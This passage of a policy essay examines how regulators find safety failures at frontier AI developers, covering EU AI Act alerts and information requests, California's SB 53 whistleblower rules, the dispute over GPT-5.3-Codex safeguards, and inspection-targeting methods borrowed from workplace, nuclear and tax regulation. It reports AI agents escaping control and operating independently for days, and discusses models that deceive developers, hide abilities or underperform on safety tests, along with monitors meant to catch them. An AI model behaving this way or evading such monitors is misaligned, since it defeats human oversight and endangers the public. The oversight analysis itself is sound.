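Article 90 also allows a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office, to issue a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter duties on systemic risk. The AI Office may then demand information and evaluate the model. The experts do not have to allege a breach, which makes the alert better suited to new dangers than any of the complaints. But they need grounds for suspicion,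 and most of what they can see is what the developer has published. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, although it would first have to know roughly what to ask for.

No complaint or insider alerted the EU to the Hugging Face attack in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026). An enforcer could test its channels by tracking how it learns about serious failures. If it keeps learning about them from the developers' own announcements, the channels are not working, however many complaints they bring in about other things.

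### California's protected insiders

California's SB 53 focuses on protecting certain employees. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may not retaliate against the employee for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53.

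The law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so an employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test can report a violation without judging how dangerous the omission was. Reporting a danger that the framework does not mention is riskier, because the employee may later have to persuade a court that the danger was specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic.

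Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer has to update the employee every month on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing does not receive the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The summaries make it harder for senior people to say later that nobody told them, and an investigator could ask to see them.

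The protection has large gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this group as "unclearly-defined". An engineer on another team who notices that nobody has switched on the monitoring may not be protected. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not protect external companies that evaluate models, even though they may see more than anyone else outside the developer. The law also does not require a developer to tell the state if it discovers a specific and substantial danger of this kind, so the state depends heavily on a few employees being willing to report it.

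From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A summary with no serious reports would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong, since the people who knew may have been contractors or afraid to report. The best check would be to estimate how many employees must have known about each breach that officials uncovered by other means. If a dozen usually knew and none of them reported it, a lack of reports elsewhere would not be reassuring.

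### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came from outsiders. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, described this as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger levels, and High is the lower one. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) lists what OpenAI is supposed to do when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. The company must tighten its security, guard against misuse by outsiders, and help other organisations defend themselves. If it uses the model on a large scale internally, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that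 deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against what they intended.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged within days of the release that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the case might become the first test of SB 53. The group's best evidence came from OpenAI's own safety report. On page 29, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project's own publication.

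OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the safety report that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on the proxies until it developed something better.

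So the dispute was about both what the framework meant and what the model could do. Outsiders could argue about the meaning as well as anyone, because the framework and the safety report were public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two independent writers on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading would be more convincing if the company had published it before it had a model to release.

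Outsiders had much less evidence about the model's abilities. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This was a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it did not prove that the newer model had crossed a threshold for which OpenAI had no firm test. The group could not question the internal experts, find out how heavily OpenAI's staff were using the model, or inspect whatever safeguards the company had. An official with the power to demand documents could have checked all of these.

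It is not clear that any official did. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations, or confirm or deny that one existed. Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Nolan reported that OpenAI's models had apparently operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that this clearly demonstrated the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said was missing in February, and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack involved different and more capable models, so it did not show that he had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did show that someone should have been checking the safeguard he had asked about.

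When California sued in November, it brought both of its claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, International Business Times UK reports. The case may produce evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but it seems unlikely to decide what the framework required in February.

The Midas Project had also learned that complaining can lead to legal demands. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed both the group and Calvin, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes. Johnston said the company wanted all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. Even if Kwon is right, a former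 employee who had spoken to the group in confidence would have had good reason to worry.

### What fraud cases suggest about insiders

There are too few cases in AI to say how often insiders come forward, but economists have studied the question in corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose jobs included looking for fraud. Industry regulators and the media accounted for 13% each.

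Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower who exposes fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

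These figures support encouraging insiders to report to an AI regulator, rather than relying on official monitors alone. They also suggest that protection from retaliation may not be enough. SB 53 lets an employee who wins a retaliation suit recover attorney's fees, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, but it does not offer a reward. The healthcare model would be awkward to copy, because a safety failure that has not yet caused harm has cost the government no money to recover. A legislature could instead pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, but under a law with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, that share would be small compared with what a researcher could earn over a career at a leading AI company.

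The comparison is weak in other ways. Fraud usually leaves false accounts and, eventually, investors who have lost money and want to know why. Someone who falsifies revenue generally knows it is wrong, whereas an employee who thinks a safety test was too easy may just have more doubts than the colleagues who approved it. The study also covers only detected frauds, and the same economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. The share of safety failures that go undetected at AI developers could well be higher, since nobody loses money when a safeguard is missing.

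### When there are more reports than officials can handle

A regulator that succeeded in encouraging complaints would have to decide which to read first. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisor in this position. In an average month, it receives 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowds (such as participants in public contests to break AI models) and 5 from experts. Each expert report takes much more work to handle, so on the paper's assumptions the experts' 5 reports take about as much work in total as the users' 25.

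The supervisor can afford only half the work that arrives. Each report has a potential damage, *d*, and an accessibility, *a*, between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The report's priority is log(1 + *ad*), so a problem scores highly if it is both damaging and easy to trigger. Cebrian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 15 months each for four policies and compared the reports that the supervisor managed to process:

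| Policy | Average potential damage of processed reports (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 |
| Random order | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| Highest priority, with a preference for varied types of risk | 458 |

Ranking reports by priority roughly tripled the potential damage that the supervisor addressed. But Cebrian and colleagues then let people respond to how the supervisor treated them, so that each group sent more reports if the supervisor often processed them and fewer if it often ignored them. Experts sent more reports, everyone else sent fewer, and problems that mainly users report began to return.

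The same mechanism could work in the opposite direction. Harm to ordinary users is visible and produces sympathetic victims. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged effects on children and adults when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those cases may be entirely justified. But if an office spends all its time on them and leaves a technical tip about a missing safeguard unanswered for six months, the next engineer will probably not bother to write. A regulator could guard against this by giving insider reports about catastrophic risks their own queue and technical staff, and by checking how long those reports wait.

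The numbers in the simulation should not be taken too seriously. Cebrian and colleagues call their models simplified and ask for data from real agencies. The advantage of ranking also depends on their assumption that the supervisor knows each report's potential damage when it arrives, which an official reading an anonymous tip would not know. Experts' reports involve the most damage because the paper assumes they do, and simulated users never report security or alignment problems. Cebrian and colleagues got similar results when they tried ranking on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations containing toxic content, but they estimated damage from an automatic toxicity score, which has little to do with catastrophic harm.

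The simulated supervisor also chooses only among the reports it receives. If nobody reports a missing safeguard, none of the four policies gives it a priority score, and the supervisor never looks for it.

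## Choosing what to inspect without complaints or past accidents

To find a missing safeguard that nobody has reported, a regulator has to inspect without a tip, and few agencies can inspect everyone they oversee. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they cover, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). These agencies need a rule for choosing which workplaces to inspect, and the usual rules depend on records of earlier accidents or violations.

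### Four rules for sending inspectors

An agency can return to the firms with the worst records, visit the firms it predicts will be most dangerous, pick firms at random, or go wherever a failure would do the most damage.

| Where inspectors go | What the agency has to know | With no accidents to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the worst records | Past injuries or violations at each firm | Works only if inspectors have already found plenty of violations |
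| Firms with the highest predicted risk | Past outcomes, and which features of a firm go with them | Statistical prediction fails, so experts have to use judgment |
| Firms picked at random | A complete list of firms | Works as before |
| Firms that could cause the worst harm | The possible damage, but not its probability | Works if someone can estimate the damage |

Regulators can use past violations to decide what to inspect, even where accidents are rare. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found 12,170 safety violations at power plants between fiscal years 1981 and 1986. No American reactor melted down in that period, but the NRC had ample violation records for comparing plants. An AI regulator has almost no such records, because hardly anyone has inspected a frontier developer.

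The records that do exist could mislead a regulator. When California asked, OpenAI reportedly admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. A rival that monitored its agents less closely would have a shorter list, so a regulator that ranked developers by reported incidents might send its inspectors to the one with the best monitoring. OSHA has had a similar problem with injury rates. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that when OSHA chooses targets only by injury rate, it visits many firms that comply fully ("sheep in wolves' clothing") and misses both firms that underreport injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet badly hurt anyone. Every frontier developer with a missing safeguard is like this last kind of firm.

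Random selection wastes many visits on firms that have done nothing wrong, but it can reveal offenders that other methods would miss. The US tax authority, the IRS, audits a random sample of about 13,000 taxpayers to estimate how many people underpay. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that the sample includes both honest taxpayers and dishonest ones whom the IRS's usual tools might miss.

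Choosing whom to inspect by the worst harm they could cause is the easiest rule to apply to AI, since a regulator can start with the companies that train the most capable models. But a regulator following this rule would give a careful developer the same priority as a careless one with an equally powerful model.

### What field experiments have found

California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but were not picked. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, and the study detected no effect on employment,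 sales or firm survival.

Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress why the study's random draw mattered. Inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to have more injuries than others even if the inspections help. Injuries also tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not anyone visits, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

The firms' own injury logs would have caused another problem, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled. Levine and his co-authors used insurance claims instead of the logs. An AI regulator should expect a similar problem, since developers may report more incidents after their first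 inspections simply because they have started writing them down.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examines where inspectors would do the most good. It uses data from a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA had allocated some of the programme's inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

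They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. Choosing those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Both methods would have prevented more injuries than OSHA's reliance on old injury records, partly because a workplace that was dangerous a few years ago may not be dangerous now. In their later article, Johnson and colleagues estimated that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, without more inspections.

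Random inspections did less well in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance barely improved.

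The regulator had been concentrating its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. This helps explain the gap, because random visits were less likely to reach those plants. An inspection that finds a moderate violation may change little if the firm knows it will face no consequences.

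These results transfer only partly to AI, because injuries and pollution are frequent and measurable and AI catastrophes are neither. OSHA could train a prediction model on tens of thousands of workplaces, and Gujarat's officials could learn from repeated visits which plants were dirty. A regulator of five developers, none of which has had a catastrophe, cannot learn to predict one this way. The finding that old records are a poor guide to present danger probably transfers, and may apply more strongly to companies that replace their models every few months. The California study is also encouraging because it shows that inspectors can reduce harm even when no accident or complaint prompted their visit.

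### Estimating the violations that inspectors missed

An inspection report lists only what the inspector noticed. If one nuclear plant has ten violations on file and another has five, the first plant may be worse, or it may have had a sharper inspector. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) tries to separate these explanations using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

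He began with a Poisson model, a standard way to describe how many events occur in a period when they happen at some average rate. He then allowed for inspectors missing violations. If a plant commits λ violations between visits and the inspector notices each with probability *d*, the report will contain λ*d* violations on average. A report of ten violations could therefore mean that the plant committed only those ten or that it committed a hundred. Finally, he allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. This helps because a later inspector can find a violation that an earlier one missed.

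A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a plant commits 10 new violations between visits and fixes everything an inspector finds. A lenient inspector who notices 40% of violations has been visiting for years. Missed violations have built up until 25 are present at each visit, of which he finds 10. His reports look steady and give no hint of the other 15. Then a strict inspector who notices 80% takes over:

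| Visit | Inspector | Violations present | Found | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenient | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | Strict | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | Strict | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | Strict | 13 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The regulator sees only how many violations each inspector finds, but it can work out what share each one misses. The strict inspector's results settle towards 10, which must be the number of new violations per period. His first three results exceed 10 by 10, 2 and 0.4, so each excess is a fifth of the one before. That means he misses a fifth of the violations present, and the 20 he found on his first visit were 80% of 25. Since 10 of those 25 were new, the lenient inspector must have found 10 and left 15 on the previous visit, which means he noticed 40%.

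Real counts are much noisier. A plant might also have deteriorated just as the new inspector arrived, so the method needs many plants and many inspections. Feinstein used his models to rank plants by how prone they were to violations and to study how much inspectors differed in their ability to detect them. He also examined how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for events significant to public health or safety.

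The correction can be large. The IRS applies a related technique to its random audits, and GAO reports that this raises the estimated tax lost when individuals underreport their income from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Almost half of the estimated loss therefore comes from income that auditors missed. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why they missed it.

These methods can't count a kind of violation that every inspector overlooks. No amount of data from ammonia inspections would have revealed the ammonium nitrate in West, Texas. The methods also need care if officials chose whom to inspect. B. Erard & Associates, a consultancy that worked with Feinstein on tax audits, points out that the IRS audits returns it already suspects, so applying the audit results to everyone else would overstate evasion.

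A regulator that oversees five developers will never have 1,000 comparable inspections, but it could have two teams examine the same things. Derman, Lieberman and Ross, in *Inspections with Unknown Detection Probabilities*, use the name "the proofreader problem" for estimating the total number of defects when nobody knows how good each inspector is. Suppose one team finds 12 missing safeguards at a developer, a second team finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's 12, so it probably caught about half of all the missing safeguards, and the total is about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 were probably missed by both.

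The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the failures are equally easy to spot. If both teams learned their methods from the same developer, they would probably overlook the same things, and the estimate would be too low.

### Risk-based regulation and its problems

Many regulators combine several of these rules by giving each firm a risk score. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how this works. The regulator decides which harms it wants to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate. It assesses the danger in what each firm does, and how far the firm's management reduces or increases that danger. It then scores the firms and assigns inspectors and other resources by score. British regulators have a statutory duty to use this approach.

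For a frontier developer, the inherent danger might depend on what its most capable model can do, and the management score might depend on its security, its monitoring and whether it keeps its promises. To score developers, the regulator has to state its priorities, which the public can then criticise. Black and Baldwin support scoring but identify several ways it can mislead.

Regulators with many past incidents can calculate how likely the next one is, but they can't do this reliably for rare events, and a score can make officials seem more certain than they were. A score of 7 out of 10 for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon may look like a measurement when it is closer to an informed guess. The probability part of the score would be especially weak for AI. A regulator might do better to publish its reasons without a score.

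Black and Baldwin note that environmental regulators' scoring systems look only at past infractions or at whether the firm has a particular management system. A developer scored on past infractions could earn a good score through years of training harmless models, and still have that score when it started training a dangerous one.

Black and Baldwin also argue that the riskiest firm may not be the best place to spend money. They imagine two companies, Millco and Scatterco. Millco presents 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement would reduce this to 20 because the company has one site and cooperative managers. Scatterco presents 90 units, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 would only reduce its risk to 70. A regulator that targeted the higher score would remove 20 units of risk when it could have removed 60.

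The criticism is correct in principle but may not matter much in practice, at least for workplace injuries. Johnson and colleagues estimated that inspecting where the most injuries were predicted did nearly as well as inspecting where the most could be prevented. The difference could matter more for AI, where one uncooperative developer might take up most of a small agency's time. Black and Baldwin advise regulators to assess cooperation separately from risk. If a regulator gave lower priority to firms that were hard to influence, firms would benefit from being uncooperative.

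Scores for individual firms can also miss dangers that run through a whole industry, as financial regulators discovered in 2007–9. Frontier developers could each receive a reasonable score while sharing the same flaw. Bank supervisors now do more "horizontal" examinations, in which they study one issue across several firms. An AI regulator could examine how every developer detects a model deliberately underperforming on a safety test, then compare their methods.

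The regulator must still decide how much risk to accept, and legislators often avoid specifying this. Tarullo (2026) points out that the US Congress has never specified how safe bank supervisors should make banks. Supervisors therefore have a lot of discretion, and people can blame them at least partly for almost any bank failure. An AI regulator with an equally vague mandate would have reason to send its inspectors wherever the next problem might embarrass it, which may not be where the worst harm would start.

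### Watching a handful of developers

Most of these methods for choosing whom to inspect exist because agencies have too many firms to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten US companies develop frontier AI. A modest agency could assign a permanent team to each, as bank supervisors already do. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Each team would then have to choose which activities inside its company to examine.

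Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations, rather than depend on the properties of particular models. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. A trigger based on the computing power used in training can miss dangerous models, because developers have found other ways to make models more capable, such as giving them longer to reason before they answer. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

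They also point to dangers that inspecting a single model would not reveal. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish an internal committee that was supposed to prevent such failures. Two models that are safe enough separately might be dangerous together, for example if a highly autonomous one could use a weaker one that knew how to make pathogens.

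One objection to the rule is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic in other fields, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. If those capabilities do spread, a regulator could keep its permanent teams at the largest developers, but it would need the other targeting rules again for everyone else.

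A team inside a large developer could combine two of those rules. It could always examine the activities that could have the worst consequences, such as training the most capable model, using it inside the company, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It could then examine a random sample of everything else, so that staff could not predict which work would be inspected.

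Random checks are good at finding common failures but often miss rare ones. Suppose a developer runs 200 internal tests of autonomous agents in a year and forgets to switch on the monitoring for 10 of them. A team that checks 20 tests at random has about a two-in-three chance of discovering the problem. If the developer forgot only once, the chance is one in ten, and that one test might be the dangerous one. The regulator could also use the random sample to judge whether its other choices of what to inspect were sensible. If the sample kept turning up failures as serious as those in the activities the team always examined, the team would have chosen the wrong activities.

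### Resident inspectors

Nuclear power is the best-known example of permanent oversight. According to GAO, the NRC assigns resident inspectors to every commercial plant, and officials at four regional offices handle most of the remaining oversight. The NRC also gives plant managers incentives to identify and report safety concerns. Its staff follow set procedures but must use professional judgment to decide whether a concern is a violation and how serious it is.

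Even a resident inspector cannot watch everything, but one finding can reveal other failures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that when an NRC inspector finds a badly maintained component, every check inside the plant that should have caught it must have failed too, including supervisors' reviews, tests and internal audits. This is a good reason for a team inspecting an AI developer to spend much of its time on the developer's own checks. If an inspector is the first to notice that an agent has no monitoring, the company needs to add monitoring and find out why its safety staff missed the problem.

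An AI inspector might not need to work at the developer's offices. A reactor inspector can look at pipes and talk to operators on site, but much of an AI company's work happens on computers, and an official could read its records elsewhere. Model weights might still be better examined on site, because sending copies to a government office would give thieves a second place to steal them. An inspector on site might also overhear that a team is behind schedule and has begun skipping tests.

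### The case for supervision and the risk of capture

Continuously watching a company is of limited use if supervisors cannot ask for what they need or act on what they learn. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision like that of banks. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They could begin by spreading good safety practices between companies and later, if they found serious risks, delay releases or revoke licences.

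Wills argues that officials should build up expertise and an early warning system before they impose rigid rules, partly because nobody knows which AI risks will prove most serious. Officials would also learn about new capabilities before the public did and could see how a developer was using its models internally. A regulator that inspected models only at release would miss much of this.

Wills accepts that supervision gives officials dangerous powers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI qualifies. The weaknesses of fixed rules and vague frameworks support the first condition, and the stakes are high enough to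 make the second plausible. The third is the most doubtful, because it depends on whether a government can hire people who understand the models well enough to challenge their developers.

Developers can pay such people far more than a public agency can. That also increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. An official may hope for a job at the developer, or may come to see its problems as its managers do after working with them every day. There have been accusations of capture in the nuclear industry. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. The evidence is old, and Project On Government Oversight was campaigning against what it saw as capture, but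 daily access to a developer doesn't help if inspectors don't look for violations.

Discretion makes capture harder to detect, because a supervisor who lets something pass can call it a judgment about priorities, and much of the work is confidential. Discretion can also lead to overreach. Wills warns that supervisors might act arbitrarily or hold back useful innovation, and that their remit might grow until it distracts them from the gravest risks. Developers might not know how to comply, and hackers might attack the regulator to steal developers' secrets.

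Agencies in other industries reduce the risk of capture by moving supervisors to a different firm every few years and making them wait before they can work for a company they oversaw. Rotation also helps reveal lax supervision. In the Feinstein example, the lenient inspector's reports looked normal until a replacement found twice as many violations. If findings at an AI developer rise sharply whenever a new supervisor arrives and then fall back, the previous supervisor was probably missing or ignoring problems. The regulator could make the same comparison sooner by having a second team re-examine some of the resident team's work.

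Another risk of supervision is that officials will start doing the company's safety work. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe a division of labour in which banks manage the frontline risks and the government keeps control of the residual risk. Under a similar division, an AI developer would still have to test its models and watch its agents. A supervisor who designed those tests would later have to judge their own work, and might be reluctant to report that it had failed.

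## Finding failures through records, audits and tests

Suppose a developer tells an inspector that it monitors its autonomous agents with a program that raises an alarm and cuts an agent off if it tries to reach computers outside the test. As far as anyone knows, no agent has ever tried. The inspector wants to find out whether the program would work if one did.

The company's records can show that someone installed the monitor and switched it on for each run. But a log without alarms looks the same whether the agents behaved or the monitor was broken. An auditor can check the log's accuracy by comparing it with the raw files of what the agents did. To learn whether the monitor catches anything, someone has to make an agent do something forbidden on purpose. If inspectors stage 20 forbidden connections and the monitor stops 18, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about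 68% to 99%. That range is wide, but inspectors would learn less about the detection rate from ten years of logs without alarms.

### Demanding the records

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, to which the AI Office belongs, can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

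*Article 101* caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also covers failing to comply with a request. If a developer knowingly or carelessly writes that its monitor ran during every test in July when it did not, the Commission can fine the developer without measuring any danger.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, or when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of national representatives.

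Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, investigators can ask for access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and may go further. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the investigators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which questions they asked and prepare the model for them next time.

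### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and used Article 91 the same month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but a legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August.

The earlier date is much more likely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already said that the Commission had used the power that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen wrote over the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

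One set of questions covered the cybersecurity and physical security measures developers use to protect their models against theft, by people or by AI. It also covered how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, says these companies received safety questions as well, but Euractiv and Mondaq both give that number for the copyright questions.

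The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models, and that others received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission describes such informal talks as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. They are quick, and engineers may speak more freely in them than in a letter approved by lawyers. But the Article 101 fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so officials who rely on informal talks give up some of their leverage over those companies.

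The legal force of the requests is also a little unclear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, the Act distinguishes simple requests from formal decisions, and a company need not answer a simple request, according to Mondaq. Under Article 91, which covers models, there is no such distinction and the provider "shall supply" the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that a company would risk a fine if it ignored the second. No company tested this. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November all of them had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

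By then the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again. According to DN, it asked them on 6 November how many incidents their agents had caused, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to October. Citing unnamed sources, it reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, the Commission had published no findings about any company's safeguards.

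One legal obstacle is that the Act exempts some research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers agents that misbehave during a developer's internal tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

A more basic obstacle is that companies cannot disclose what they do not know. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press.

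Officials can find more failures by asking developers for raw records instead of descriptions. If they ask how a developer monitors its agents, it will send a well-written account of its policy. They can instead request a list of every July test in which an agent had network access, with the hours the monitor was running. The developer then has to search its files and may discover a gap it had missed. Officials can compare the list with what victims, journalists and other companies have found. If outsiders keep finding incidents that are missing from the developer's replies, its records are incomplete, whether or not anyone lied.

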